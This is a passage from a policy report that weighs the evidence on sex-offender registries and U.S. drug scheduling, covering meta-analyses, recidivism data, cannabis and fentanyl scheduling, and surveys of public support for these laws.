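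A change to North Carolina's law came closer to a random experiment. In 2006 the state added 20 years to its ten-year registration period, but only for people still on the register on 1 December. People who had registered slightly too early to be affected left after ten years, while otherwise similar people stayed on. The economist Carr found no difference in sexual reoffending between the two groups. The design is excellent, but the numbers are small. Zgoba and Mitchell's figures, from an earlier version of Carr's paper, give an odds ratio of 0.77 with an interval from 0.36 to 1.63, which cannot rule out a large effect in either direction.

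Minnesota is the main exception to these null results. Duwe and Donnay studied 155 people whom the state had judged most likely to reoffend, at a time when it gave the public broad notice of only about a tenth of its sex offenders. These people reoffended sexually much less often than similar people who had left prison before the law (odds ratio about 0.30, interval 0.13 to 0.68). Agan and Prescott consider this the only credible evidence that notification reduces reoffending, but note that the comparison group left prison in earlier years and that officials had discretion over whom to include. Still, notification could plausibly work here, because neighbours had only a few names to remember and good reason to do so.

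In Baltimore County, Maryland, Agan and Prescott found that reported sex offences rose after notification in neighbourhoods with many registrants, compared with other neighbourhoods. But rapes of adults and offences against children fell there. It is unclear from the data whether registrants reoffended less in those categories or went to places where nobody knew them.

### Averaging eighteen studies

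A meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies into one estimate, which can reveal effects that the individual studies were too small to detect. Zgoba and Mitchell pooled 18 studies and reported an odds ratio of 0.962 for recidivism of all kinds (95 percent confidence interval 0.685 to 1.351). For sexual recidivism alone, the odds ratio was 0.978 (0.609 to 1.572).

The main interval allows for anything from a 31 percent cut in the odds of reoffending to a 35 percent increase. A cut that large would matter to any legislator. Zgoba and Mitchell therefore found no evidence of an effect, which does not justify their conclusion that the laws have none.

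The interval is wide because the studies' odds ratios vary so much, from 0.18, which would mean that the laws prevent most reoffending, to 25.5, which would mean that they greatly increase it. Zgoba and Mitchell report an I-squared of 98.89, meaning that chance explains only about 1 percent of this variation. The rest comes from differences in the laws, the populations or the quality of the research. Zgoba and Mitchell did not exclude studies for weak methods, and they acknowledge that doing so might have changed the result.

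The odds ratio of 25.5 comes from Fundack's doctoral dissertation on Maryland. If 5 percent of people reoffended without a registry, that ratio would mean that 57 percent reoffended with one. No other study in this literature found a difference nearly that large. Zgoba and Mitchell noticed that it was an outlier but kept it in their analysis.

The following calculation, which is this report's and not Zgoba and Mitchell's, checks how much that decision matters. Researchers average odds ratios on a logarithmic scale, so that a halving (−0.69) and a doubling (+0.69) cancel out. When results vary as much as these do, the usual method, a random-effects model, gives studies nearly equal weight whatever their size, so a simple average should come close to the published figure.

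The logarithms of the 18 odds ratios add up to −0.69. Their average is −0.038, which converts to an odds ratio of 0.962, the same as the published result. Fundack's dissertation contributes +3.24 to that total, which offsets most of the −3.93 from the other 17 studies. Without it, the average is −0.231, which converts to an odds ratio of 0.79.

| Studies in the simple average | Odds ratio | Rough 95% interval |
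|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 0.96 | 0.59 to 1.56 |
| Without Fundack (25.5) | 0.79 | 0.60 to 1.05 |
| Without Fundack or Bouffard and Askew (0.18) | 0.87 | 0.70 to 1.08 |

The rough intervals come from the spread of the logarithms. All of them include 1, so dropping the outlier does not show that registries work. Dropping results after seeing them is also bad practice. But removing one dissertation changes the estimate from almost no effect to a one-fifth reduction in the odds, so the estimate can't support a confident claim of no effect.

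The last row of the table also leaves out the lowest result, from Bouffard and Askew's study of sex-offence charges in Harris County, Texas, because there is reason to doubt it. The meta-analysis records an 82 percent reduction, but according to Agan and Prescott, the study found that the registration laws made no difference to the number of charges. The South Carolina study by Letourneau and colleagues has a similar problem. It found no relationship between registration and recidivism, but appears in the meta-analysis as a statistically significant 15 percent increase in the odds. Zgoba and Mitchell say they used raw rather than adjusted comparisons, which could explain the difference, since the raw figures don't account for how long each man was free to reoffend.

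The meta-analysis represents Prescott and Rockoff's study with a single odds ratio of 1.50. They estimated separate effects for registration and notification that mostly cancel each other out, and no single number can represent that finding. Their 328,260 cases also make up most of the 474,640 "formerly incarcerated individuals" in the meta-analysis, but these cases are crimes that police recorded, not people. The other 17 studies have a combined sample of 146,380.

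Zgoba and Mitchell also report a fixed-effect model, which assumes that every study measures the same true effect and gives more weight to more precise studies, usually the larger ones. In this model, the laws significantly reduce recidivism overall (0.865) but significantly increase sexual recidivism (1.069). Both figures are statistically significant because the model ignores the obvious disagreement between studies, so giving more weight to larger studies does not make the result more reliable.

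The Washington State Institute for Public Policy (WSIPP) did its own meta-analysis and states its uncertainty better. Its *Sex offender registration and community notification* estimates a 30 percent chance that the benefits exceed the costs, with an average loss of $1,876 per registrant. That estimate counts only the effect on people already registered. WSIPP could not put a value on deterring first offences, the effect of notification that has better evidence.

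### The claim that reoffending is "frightening and high"

The case for registering so many people for so long depends on how often they reoffend. In *Frightening and High*, Ellman and Ellman (2015) traced the source of the estimate that American courts have relied on most.

In 1986 *Psychology Today* published an article co-written by Freeman-Longo, a counsellor, about the treatment programme he ran for sex offenders in an Oregon prison. The article stated that "as many as 80%" of untreated sex offenders commit more offences after release, and contrasted this with a lower figure for men who had completed the programme. It gave no source for either figure.

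Two years later the Justice Department published a manual for prison therapists that repeated the 80 percent figure and cited only the magazine. The US Solicitor General then cited the manual in a brief to the Supreme Court in *McKune v. Lile* (2002), a case about a Kansas prison treatment programme. Justice Kennedy's opinion gave the figure for untreated offenders, with the manual as its only source, and referred to "a frightening and high risk of recidivism". In 2003 Kennedy quoted the phrase in *Smith v. Doe*, the decision that let Alaska apply its registry to convictions that predated it. This time he applied the phrase to sex offenders in general, not only untreated ones.

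Ellman and Ellman found the phrase in 91 judicial opinions and in briefs in 101 cases. In one of the opinions, Iowa's Supreme Court upheld the state's residence restriction because "numerous authorities" had recognised the risk, but it cited only *Smith*. North Carolina's counsel was still using the argument in 2017, telling the US Supreme Court that the Court itself had recognised sex offenders' high rate of recidivism (*Dubious Data Belies Supreme Court’s Stance on Repeat Sex Offenders*, a *New York Times* column from that year). Freeman-Longo had already written that registration laws "may do more harm than good".

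The Solicitor General's brief in *Smith* described sex offenders as "the least likely to be cured" and "the most likely to reoffend", and attributed the description to the Justice Department. The words came from a Texas state senator's speech at a 1998 conference on registries, where she introduced them as something she liked to say. Jessica's Law, California's 2006 ballot measure on sex offenders, quoted them as the findings of a Justice Department report.

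The claim could still be true despite its worthless source, and Michigan has the best recent data for checking it. Hanson, Marquez Alcala and Prescott (2025), in *How Public Registries Obscure Sexual Recidivism Risk*, obtained records on all 45,145 people subject to the state's registration law in January 2023. They measured new convictions for sex offences and did not count time in prison as time at risk.

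| Years in the community after release | Share with a new sex-offence conviction |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3 to 5 percent |
| 10 | 6 to 7 percent |
| 15 | 9 percent |
| 20 | 10 percent |

The risk also falls with time. Among people who had gone five years without a new sex offence, about 2 percent were convicted of one in the next five. Hanson and colleagues estimate that 17,000 to 19,000 of Michigan's 35,000 registrants living in the community now pose no more risk than the average man, whose lifetime chance of a first sex-offence conviction is about 2 percent. The estimate assumes that the registrants started with a typical mix of risk levels, because individual risk scores existed for only about a tenth of them.

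Michigan assigns people on its registry to tiers by offence, and those in the top tier must register for life. Among people with scores, a standard risk test rated 28 percent of the top tier as above average risk, compared with 63 percent of the lowest tier. A parent who uses the tiers on the website to judge who poses the most risk will therefore be misled.

Convictions miss unreported offences and many reported ones. In Prescott and Rockoff's data, only about a quarter of reported sex offences led to an arrest. The true share who reoffend must therefore be higher than 10 percent, and nobody knows how much higher. Hanson and colleagues answer that their comparison with other men still holds as long as police catch both groups at similar rates. That is reasonable for ranking risks, but a worried parent wants to know how many children registrants abuse, and the comparison doesn't establish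 that.

Hanson and colleagues also answer the objection that the rates are low because the registry works. They say that sexual reoffending has fallen in Canada too, where the public cannot see the register, and that it was falling in American states before these laws began. Their risk model is also based almost entirely on data from places without public notification. All three worked on the data as paid or retained experts for people suing Michigan over its registry, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced their analysis.

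People with a sexual conviction are still more likely to commit a sex offence within five years of release than people imprisoned for other crimes, about 2 percent of whom do. Whether the difference justifies decades of registration is partly a question of values. Hanson and colleagues cite a study in which 54 percent of jurors thought a 1 percent chance of reoffending was enough to justify locking someone up indefinitely after their sentence. By that standard, almost any rate is alarming, including the rate for men with no criminal record.

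Oregon briefly moved towards using this evidence. In 2024 its Court of Appeals ruled that officials classifying registrants had to assess each registrant's current risk, which meant considering years without an offence. The legislature changed the law in 2025 so that officials could consider only the risk at the time of sentencing or release.

### The best case for registries

The most promising argument for notification is that it deters people who have never been convicted, so it could be worth having even if it doesn't stop registrants from reoffending. If 95 of every 100 sex offences come from people with no earlier sex offence, stopping all reoffending would prevent five, while deterring a tenth of first offences would prevent nine or ten.

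Some evidence supports this. Prescott and Rockoff's estimate of 12.8 percent is close to a separate result from South Carolina, where first-time arrests for sex offences fell by 11 percent after the state opened its register to the public in 1995. Researchers in New York found a fall in first-time child molestation arrests that was not quite statistically significant.

The South Carolina researchers found no further fall when the register went online in 1999, although a website exposes people far more than a paper file in a sheriff's office. A later analysis of the same state, using different methods, did find a further fall. Agan and Prescott call the evidence mixed but take seriously the idea that notification deters. They note that longer prison sentences add little deterrence, which is a reason to doubt that a penalty starting after prison would add much. But a man who sees little difference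 between ten and twelve years in prison may still be terrified of his neighbours finding out.

The other main argument for registries is that they help police identify and catch suspects, and Zgoba and Mitchell acknowledge research suggesting that they do. Bierie and Budd studied sex offences by strangers in six states and found that police closed cases faster where they could use a registry. Faster arrests would be valuable even if registries deterred nobody, since offenders in prison cannot attack people outside it. But Prescott and Rockoff found no significant change in the chance of an arrest or the time it took. Faster arrests could also mean that registrants were committing more crimes, or more careless ones.

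A register can help only if the offender is already on it. Researchers examined the records of 136 men whom Massachusetts had classed as "sexual psychopaths". Even in this unusually dangerous group, only 27 percent had an earlier conviction that would have put them on the register before their latest sex crime.

Prescott and Rockoff suggest a compromise in which most sex offenders register with the police but only a small number are listed publicly. This fits their results and those from Minnesota, and it would stop exposing thousands of people whose risk has faded. But they admit that if fear of exposure deters first offences, a shorter public list might deter fewer of them. No American state now keeps its whole register private, so their evidence that registration alone helps comes from a few years in the 1990s, when the laws were new and the registers were small.

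## The record of drug scheduling, where the rule limits the research

Researchers can evaluate a sex-offender registry without police permission, but to give a Schedule I drug to patients or mice, they need permission from the agency that enforces the ban. When there is little evidence that a Schedule I drug works, the drug may be useless, or the law may have prevented the research needed to test it.

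### How a drug gets into a schedule

The Controlled Substances Act lets the Attorney General schedule drugs, who usually delegates this to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Ordinarily, the DEA asks the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for a scientific review. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is part of HHS, considers eight factors: the drug's potential for abuse, its pharmacological effects, the state of scientific knowledge about it, the history and pattern of its abuse, the extent and seriousness of that abuse, the risk to public health, the risk of dependence, and whether people use it to make a drug that is already controlled. HHS then recommends a schedule and the DEA decides. The Government Accountability Office's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021) reports that the DEA cannot control a drug if HHS advises against it.

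The government can also schedule drugs more quickly. In an emergency, the DEA can put a substance in Schedule I for two years, with a possible one-year extension, after considering only the pattern of abuse, its scope and the risk to public health. It does not have to consider what the drug does in the body. Congress can schedule a drug by statute without considering any of the factors, and the Attorney General can schedule one to meet a treaty obligation without making the usual findings.

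The Schedule I criteria of abuse potential, medical use and safety look like scientific questions, but Congress never defined the terms. Kreit (2026) notes in *How Marijuana Rescheduling Could Transform the Controlled Substances Act* that the DEA has long read them strictly. In 1992 the agency settled on five conditions for accepted medical use. Chemists must know the drug's composition and be able to reproduce it, there must be adequate safety studies, well-controlled trials must show that it works, qualified experts must accept it, and the evidence must be widely available. A drug that misses any of the five has no accepted medical use, so the test treats a drug that nobody has tried in patients the same as one that failed its trials.

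*Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers* (Marks, 2025) argues that law enforcement officials have taken over decisions that Congress meant for health experts. GAO auditors found in 2026 that the DEA had agreed with HHS in all 84 cases that reached a final decision, which counts against the strongest version of that claim (Hasse, 2026, *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork*). But HHS had itself applied the DEA's strict definition for years, so the agreement is weak evidence that HHS decided independently. The count also leaves out cases that never reached a decision.

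### What Schedule I requires of a researcher

A pharmacologist who wants to test a Schedule I drug on patients needs authorisation from her university and her state before the DEA will register her. The FDA reviews her protocol. She must lock the drug away, limit how many staff can reach it, keep records of her stock, and accept inspections. Until recently she also had to register each site separately and amend her registration to work with another substance. The DEA caps how much of each Schedule I drug manufacturers may produce for research each year. From 1968 until 2021, cannabis researchers had only one legal domestic source, the University of Mississippi.

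The best official figures on delay come from GAO. Between February 2018 and January 2020, 28 researchers applied to study chemical relatives of fentanyl, and the DEA approved all of them. The median federal review took about two months once an application was complete. Officials at the National Institutes of Health and some research organisations told GAO that getting every approval for a Schedule I study, including those from states and universities, can take more than a year.

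The 100 percent approval rate covers only people who applied. It leaves out any scientist who looked at the paperwork and chose another drug, and GAO did not interview the 28 who went ahead. It heard instead from 11 organisations representing researchers, several of which thought that the rules reduce the amount of research. The articles GAO cites for the same point are mostly arguments by scientists and lawyers, not counts of abandoned studies. The National Academies of Sciences also concluded in 2017 that Schedule I status impedes cannabis research. Much informed opinion holds that scheduling limits research, and this is plausible, but nobody has produced a good estimate of how many studies it has prevented.

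### How strong the loop is

Critics describe a loop that begins when officials place a drug in Schedule I because no one has shown that it has a medical use. The placement makes trials slower and more expensive and deters funders, so fewer trials take place. When someone petitions to reschedule the drug, officials look for large, well-controlled trials, do not find them, and conclude that it still has no accepted medical use.

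Officials have reasoned this way, and a court has approved. In *Americans for Safe Access v. DEA* (2013), campaigners cited more than 200 published studies of medical cannabis. A federal appeals court held that the DEA could reasonably insist on well-controlled trials like those the FDA requires for a new medicine, and that the campaigners had no such trials.

Companies and charities have still taken Schedule I drugs all the way through trials. GW Pharmaceuticals tested purified cannabidiol, a compound from the cannabis plant, while it was in Schedule I. In a trial of 120 children and young adults with a severe form of epilepsy, the median number of convulsive seizures fell from 12.4 a month to 5.9 on the drug, and from 14.9 to 14.1 on placebo. After the FDA approved the medicine in June 2018, the DEA moved it to Schedule V that September and stopped controlling it in 2020.

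The DEA placed MDMA (ecstasy) in Schedule I in 1985, against the wishes of psychiatrists who were using it in therapy. A charity raised money for decades to test it as a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. Results from the two final-stage trials, which had just under 200 patients between them, did not appear until 2021 and 2023. The FDA refused approval in 2024 and asked for another trial. One of its main concerns was that patients could usually tell whether they had taken MDMA or a placebo. The drug's effects cause this problem, so it would exist under any schedule.

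A trial of smoked cannabis for veterans with the same disorder shows both how long approval can take and the danger of assuming what the missing trials would have found. The FDA cleared the trial in 2011, but the DEA did not approve it until 2016. Some of the delay had other causes, including the lead researcher losing her university post. In the results, published in 2021, none of the three kinds of cannabis worked better than placebo in the 80 veterans who took part.

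Scheduling may not fully explain the collapse of clinical research on LSD. The collapse came around the time Congress put the drug in Schedule I in 1970, but Congress had already tightened the standards for all drug trials in 1962, and Sandoz, the company that made LSD, had stopped supplying it in the mid-1960s. A group in Maryland continued treating patients with LSD into the 1970s.

These cases suggest that scheduling makes research more expensive. A company with a patentable product can cover the added cost, since approval will bring in sales. Scheduling most hinders research on plants and old molecules that nobody can patent, but those would struggle to attract trial funding under any schedule. Separating the effect of scheduling from that of lacking a patent would take a comparison of similar drugs in different schedules, or of the same drug before and after a move.

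### Cannabis from 1970 to 2026

Congress provisionally put cannabis in Schedule I in 1970. Roger Egeberg, the senior federal health official who advised on the bill, wrote that there was a considerable gap in knowledge about the plant and recommended keeping it in Schedule I "at least until the completion of certain studies now underway". The Act also set up a commission to study the drug. President Nixon appointed nine of its thirteen members, including the chairman, Raymond Shafer, a former Republican governor of Pennsylvania.

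The Shafer commission reported in March 1972. It advised that it should no longer be a crime to possess cannabis for personal use or to pass small amounts to someone else without profit, but that growing or selling it for profit should stay illegal. Nixon, who had said the year before that he would not follow a recommendation to legalise the drug, rejected the report. Campaigners often cite this as the moment when politics overrode science, which is fair for the penalties but not for the Schedule I finding on medical use. The commission's main advice was about how the law should treat users, and it had not shown that cannabis was an effective medicine, so that finding would have stood even if Nixon had accepted the report.

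The National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws (NORML) filed the first petition to reschedule cannabis in 1972, and the government considered it only after repeated court orders. In 1988 the DEA's own administrative law judge recommended moving cannabis to Schedule II. The agency's head refused, and the courts upheld the refusal in 1994, 22 years after the petition. The DEA turned down later petitions in 2001, 2011 and 2016. HHS agreed each time, which does not fit well with the idea that police officials were overruling doctors.

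In August 2023 HHS reversed its position and recommended Schedule III, using a new and looser test for accepted medical use. It asked whether licensed practitioners had widespread experience with the drug under state law, and whether some credible scientific evidence supported at least one use. HHS counted more than 30,000 practitioners in 43 jurisdictions who were authorised to recommend cannabis, and found credible support for treating pain, nausea and loss of appetite. No decisive new trial had appeared since 2016. Cannabis got past the limits that scheduling placed on research because HHS changed the standard of proof. The states made that change possible, since nearly all of them had allowed medical use without waiting for the federal government.

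On 23 April 2026 the Justice Department moved some marijuana to Schedule III. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026), the order covers FDA-approved products that contain marijuana, and marijuana that a business handles under a state medical licence. It took effect on 28 April, according to Gibson Dunn's *DEA Downschedules State Medical Marijuana to Schedule III* (2026). Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche used the treaty route, so he did not have to make the usual findings, although he wrote that he had chosen the schedule closest to HHS's advice. All other marijuana stayed in Schedule I, so the schedule of a cannabis plant in the United States now depends on its grower's licence.

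The order also lets researchers use cannabis from state-licensed suppliers without penalty. But the separate registration rules that Congress made for cannabis research in 2022 still apply, so the Congressional Research Service says the move may have a limited effect on research. The move is therefore not a good test of how much Schedule I holds research back.

The wider proposal, to move all marijuana to Schedule III, went to a hearing in the summer of 2026. DEA's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM)* (2026) lists transcripts for eleven days. The agency admitted only opponents of the change as outside participants. When they attacked HHS's new standard, a DEA lawyer replied that the hearing was not the place to challenge it, according to Law360's *Marijuana Rescheduling Critics Assail Government's Standard*. On 29 September the judge, Derek Julius, paused the case to consider the GAO report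 on scheduling, which had found gaps in the agencies' written procedures. NORML's *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026) reports that he admitted the report as evidence but refused to take more testimony. The parties had filed their last briefs by 6 November, according to *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (Angell, 2026).

At the start of December the judge had not yet made a recommendation, and the government will make the final decision. State-licensed medical businesses that applied for federal registration faced a DEA deadline of 29 November. Jackson (2026), in *DEA's Medical Cannabis Rules Are Working As Intended*, complains that the agency's rules make sense for a pharmaceutical but not for a plant. Even after a full move to Schedule III, recreational sales would remain illegal under federal law, and the mandatory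 minimum sentences that apply to marijuana by weight would remain in force.

### Whether the schedules follow harm

If the schedules reflected danger, the drugs in the strictest class would do the most damage. The best-known attempt to check this is a British ranking of 20 drugs, which the psychopharmacologist David Nutt and two colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2010. A panel of experts scored each drug on 16 kinds of harm, nine to the user and seven to other people, and weighted the kinds by importance to get a total out of 100.

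| Drug | Harm score | UK class in 2010 | US schedule in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 72 | None | None |
| Heroin | 55 | A | I |
| Crack cocaine | 54 | A | II |
| Methamphetamine | 33 | A | II |
| Tobacco | 26 | None | None |
| Cannabis | 20 | B | I |
| Ecstasy | 9 | A | I |
| LSD | 7 | A | I |

Nutt and his colleagues calculated a correlation of 0.04 between their harm scores and the British drug classes, which is effectively no relationship. The American schedules seem to match harm no better, since LSD and ecstasy are in the strictest schedule while crack and methamphetamine are one step below it.

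The American mismatch is partly by design. Schedule II is for dangerous drugs that doctors can use, and doctors occasionally prescribe methamphetamine and use cocaine as an anaesthetic. Under the DEA's reading, a fairly safe drug can still belong in Schedule I if nobody has proved that it treats anything, although the Act also requires a high potential for abuse.

In 2011, the drug-policy researchers Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson raised a deeper objection, arguing that a single harm score is the wrong basis for scheduling because much of a drug's harm depends on how people use it and on the laws around it. Alcohol scores high partly because it is legal and so many people drink, and some of heroin's harm comes from dirty needles and an illegal market. LSD's low score reflects its use under a ban. Legislators need to know how much harm would change if the law changed, and the ranking cannot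 tell them. A larger European panel later produced very similar scores, but it used the same method, so the objection applies there too. The ranking is decent evidence that the classes were not built on measured harm, but it does little to show where any particular drug should go.

In early 2009, while Nutt chaired the British government's drug advisory council, he published an article comparing the risks of ecstasy with those of horse riding. The Home Secretary rebuked him for trivialising the dangers of drugs. Her successor dismissed him that October, after he argued in a lecture that alcohol and tobacco were more harmful than LSD, ecstasy and cannabis.

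### Scheduling thousands of drugs at once

Fentanyl is an opioid painkiller 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine. It is in Schedule II because hospitals use it. Chemists can alter the molecule in many ways. In the 2010s traffickers sold altered versions that were not yet on any schedule, and another appeared each time the DEA listed one.

On 6 February 2018 the DEA used its emergency power to put all fentanyl-related substances in Schedule I. The order covered any substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of chemical change, unless the law already listed it by name. This definition includes thousands of compounds, many of which no one has ever made. Emergency orders can last three years at most, but Congress extended this one by statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025) reports ten extensions.

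The extensions were meant to allow time to gather evidence. In February 2020 the DEA asked HHS to assess the whole class on the eight factors. The Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues* notes that HHS officials had already doubted this was feasible. In December 2021 Throckmorton, an FDA official, told Congress that a finding for the class was "not possible" (*The Overdose Crisis*, 2021), because the class was too large and there were data on fewer than 30 of its members. Some of the members that scientists had tested did not activate the opioid receptor that makes fentanyl dangerous.

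By March 2021 HHS had finished full reviews of 15 substances in the class and found that all 15 belonged in Schedule I. These were not a random sample, because the DEA had picked them from substances turning up in police laboratories, and traffickers have no reason to sell a compound that does nothing. The reviews show that the drugs on the street were dangerous, but they are weak evidence about the thousands of other substances in the class. GAO also reports that of 31 fentanyl relatives that the DEA had scheduled by name and that would otherwise have fallen in the class, five are in Schedule II because they have medical uses. One of the five is remifentanil, which anaesthetists use during surgery. That sample is skewed too, since drug companies had developed the useful ones, but it shows that the class could contain a medicine.

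On 16 July 2025 the HALT Fentanyl Act permanently placed the class of fentanyl-related substances in Schedule I. It also applies the mandatory minimum sentences for fentanyl analogues to the whole class, so trafficking 10 grams of a mixture containing any detectable amount carries at least five years in prison. The Senate passed the bill 84 to 16 and the House 321 to 104, whereas nobody voted against making Washington's residence restriction permanent.

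In 2021, HHS and the Justice Department proposed permanent control of the class with a faster way to remove substances from it. HHS could have judged a single substance mainly on whether it acts like an opioid, and the Justice Department would have had 90 days to remove or downgrade a harmless one. Congress left out the faster procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) confirms that a substance can leave the class only through the ordinary procedure or another statute. This is the clearest case of hardening in the drug record, because the government's own scientists had told Congress that the class probably included substances that did not belong there.

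In the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), the U.S. Congress loosened the research rules for every Schedule I drug. A scientist who already has a registration for Schedule I or II research can now start a new study 30 days after notifying the Attorney General. If a scientist has no registration, the government has 45 days to grant one or begin formal steps to refuse it. One registration can cover several sites in the same city or county, and adding a second drug from the same schedule no longer requires a new inspection. Researchers can also make small quantities of a drug for their own studies, but they cannot grow cannabis.

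The 30-day and 45-day routes cover only studies that HHS, the Defense Department or the Department of Veterans Affairs conducts or funds, and studies of drugs that the FDA has cleared for human trials. Charity-funded studies of cells or animals, which make up much of the early work on unknown compounds, have to use the old procedure. Congress gave the Justice Department's inspector general a year to report on fentanyl research under these provisions, but did not make the class's place in Schedule I depend on the result.

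### The case for scheduling first

Defenders of class-wide control argue that a chemist can design a new opioid in less time than the FDA needs to review the last one. These drugs can be extremely potent: carfentanil, a relative of fentanyl, is roughly 10,000 times as potent as morphine. If officials wait for proof of abuse, defenders say, that proof will come from users' deaths. The attorneys general of every state told Congress that the old system always lagged behind new drugs. Prosecutors could bring charges under a 1986 law on drug analogues, but they had to prove to each new jury that the substance resembled a controlled drug in structure and effect, and different juries reached different conclusions.

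They add that a molecule's structure is a good guide to its effects, because pharmacologists have studied opioids for decades and can often predict what a small change will do. The order also seemed to do little harm to medicine when it began, because in November 2017 HHS confirmed that no substance in the class was part of an approved drug application or an active investigation for one. DEA officials also cite a 1985 case as proof that the system corrects itself. The agency made an emergency listing of two fentanyl relatives that turned out to have no potential for abuse, and it removed them the next year.

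This is a good argument for an emergency order but a weaker one for a permanent law with no quick way to take drugs off the schedule, since the 1985 listings were temporary and someone tested the drugs. Throckmorton accepted the whole case for class control but still wanted a quick way to release harmless compounds. He pointed out that small changes to morphine-like drugs can produce naloxone, which reverses overdoses. The R Street Institute's *When it comes to fentanyl-related substances, testing—not classwide scheduling—could save lives* goes further and calls for the government to test the substances one by one.

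In *Combatting Existing and Emerging Drug Threats*, Westlake (2025), a former chairman of Wisconsin's medical board, called class scheduling "a proven strategy" for stopping new fentanyl relatives. Police laboratories' reports of relatives not listed by name did fall 89 percent, from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in the next two years. But the later count left out 11 drugs that the DEA had listed by name shortly before the class order. Laboratories reported those drugs another 5,065 times in 2018 and 2019, and including them makes the fall about 17 percent. China also banned the class in 2019, and GAO did not try to separate the causes. The order may well have discouraged chemists from inventing new versions, which was its main purpose, but these figures cannot prove it.

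Critics also overreach when they cite rising overdose deaths as proof that the policy failed, because most fentanyl cases involve fentanyl itself, which the class order did not affect. Prosecutors rarely used the order at first. GAO counted eight cases by December 2020, and only three people had been sentenced under it by the end of the 2020 fiscal year. That is too few to show either much benefit from prosecutions or the mass imprisonment that civil rights groups feared, although the order could still have deterred people without prosecutions.

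Some support for the HALT Act does not depend on this evidence. Senator Cornyn, who backed the act, lists among its purposes that "victims and their families receive justice". No count of laboratory reports could refute that purpose. But justice for victims is a reason to punish people who sell deadly drugs, and it does not extend to a compound that turns out to be harmless.

The same dispute has already started over opioids outside the fentanyl family. On 1 July 2026 the DEA proposed an emergency listing for four of them, including SR-17018. SSDP (2026), a student group that campaigns on drug policy, published a petition asking the agency to drop SR-17018 from the proposal or at least wait 180 days. If the listing goes ahead, the HALT Act lets scientists who already hold a Schedule I research registration continue their work on SR-17018, provided they apply to add it within 90 days. A laboratory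 without a Schedule I registration would have to stop its work on the substance until the DEA granted one.

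## Surveys, experiments and votes on why these laws last

Congress put the whole fentanyl class in Schedule I permanently after a government scientist had warned that some of its members might be harmless. Many American states have kept their residence restrictions on sex offenders despite years of evaluations with discouraging results. The simplest explanation is that most voters want such laws, as surveys confirm. Researchers disagree about why that support persists despite bad news about the laws' effects. They also have to consider that most laws last, including ones that nobody feels strongly about.

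### What people say they would support

Levenson, Brannon and colleagues (2007) surveyed 193 residents of Melbourne, Florida, for *Public Perceptions About Sex Offenders and Community Protection Policies*. Seventy-three percent agreed at least partly that they would support sex-offender policies even if science had not shown that the policies reduce sexual abuse. Respondents overwhelmingly wanted registrants' details made public but were less supportive of residence restrictions.

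This was a convenience sample from one town, but other researchers have since asked similar questions elsewhere. *Shooting the Messenger* (2023), a study of how the public judges experts on crime, collects several of the results, including those from a 2014 survey of Ohio residents and a national survey by Socia and Harris (2016). Campbell and Newheiser (2019), in *Must the Show Go On?*, put a similar statement to participants in their experiments.

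| Respondents | Position they took | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Florida residents (Levenson and colleagues) | Would support the policies with no scientific evidence that they reduce sexual abuse | 73% |
| Ohio residents | The state should enforce the policies even with no scientific evidence for them | 51% |
| National online panel (Socia and Harris) | Research findings would not change their view of registration and notification | 58% |
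| Online volunteers (Campbell and Newheiser) | Would favour the laws without any evidence that they stop sex crime | 56% |

Most of the survey questions are too loosely worded to show that the public does not care whether the laws work, though people often cite these figures as proof of it. The phrase "no scientific evidence" covers both policies that nobody has tested and policies that have failed their tests, and a parent can sensibly accept an untested precaution. Only the national survey asked whether research would change people's minds, and respondents had to guess how they would react to findings they had not seen.

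### Showing people the evidence

Koon-Magnin (2015), in *Perceptions of and support for sex offender policies*, randomly assigned some respondents in two Alabama samples to read that no scientific evidence showed that notification policies reduce sexual abuse. They supported the policies as strongly as the respondents who had not read this. In 2018 Rydberg and colleagues varied both the message and its source. About 83 percent of their respondents supported residence restrictions, and it made little difference whether the claim that the laws fail came from a parole officer, a police analyst or a summary of research.

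Campbell and Newheiser had more success. Across three experiments, 997 people rated registration and residence restrictions, read evidence that the laws do not reduce sex crimes, and rated them again. Support fell by an average of 0.69 standard deviations but remained 0.46 standard deviations above the scale's midpoint. Participants rated the evidence as strong and credible, so most were not simply refusing to believe it.

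That fall is fairly large by the usual conventions in psychology, though later researchers describe it as small. It may be inflated, because people who rate the same law twice, with a critical text in between, can guess what the experimenter expects. *Changing Views of Sex Offender Policies* (2025) partly avoided this problem by giving one group a refutation of common misconceptions and another a neutral description of the laws. It found only a modest fall in support in both of its studies.

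Krauss, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Changing the Public's Crime Control Theater Attitudes*, tested whether videos about the harm the laws do would reduce support for them. Some of the 217 participants saw a factual video and others saw a story about one offender. The story was more emotional and engaging, but it reduced support no more than the factual video did. In a second experiment with 133 people, support was still lower a week later.

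Participants in the first experiment became less supportive of the laws but did not rate them as any less effective, so they seem to have been swayed by the damage the laws do rather than by doubts about whether they work. This may not help reformers, because Rydberg and colleagues found that a message about side effects worked no better than one about public safety.

### Taboo trade-offs

If sexual abuse of children is a taboo harm, we would expect people to resent anyone who weighs it against money. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues tested the general idea with a story about a hospital administrator. In one version, he can pay for a five-year-old boy's liver transplant or spend the same million dollars on the hospital's other needs. In another, he must choose between two children who both need the operation. Participants thought better of him for agonising over which child to save, but worse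 of him for agonising over whether to spend the money on the boy, even if he saved him.

None of their experiments concerned sex-offender law, but the contrast suggests why the framing of a reform might matter. Asking what a registry costs for each crime it prevents puts a price on children's safety, while asking whether the same money would protect more children elsewhere compares two ways of keeping children safe. The legal scholar Logan (2025), in *The Perils of Panicked Legislation*, makes the second kind of comparison by pointing to the backlog of unanalysed DNA samples from sexual assault cases.

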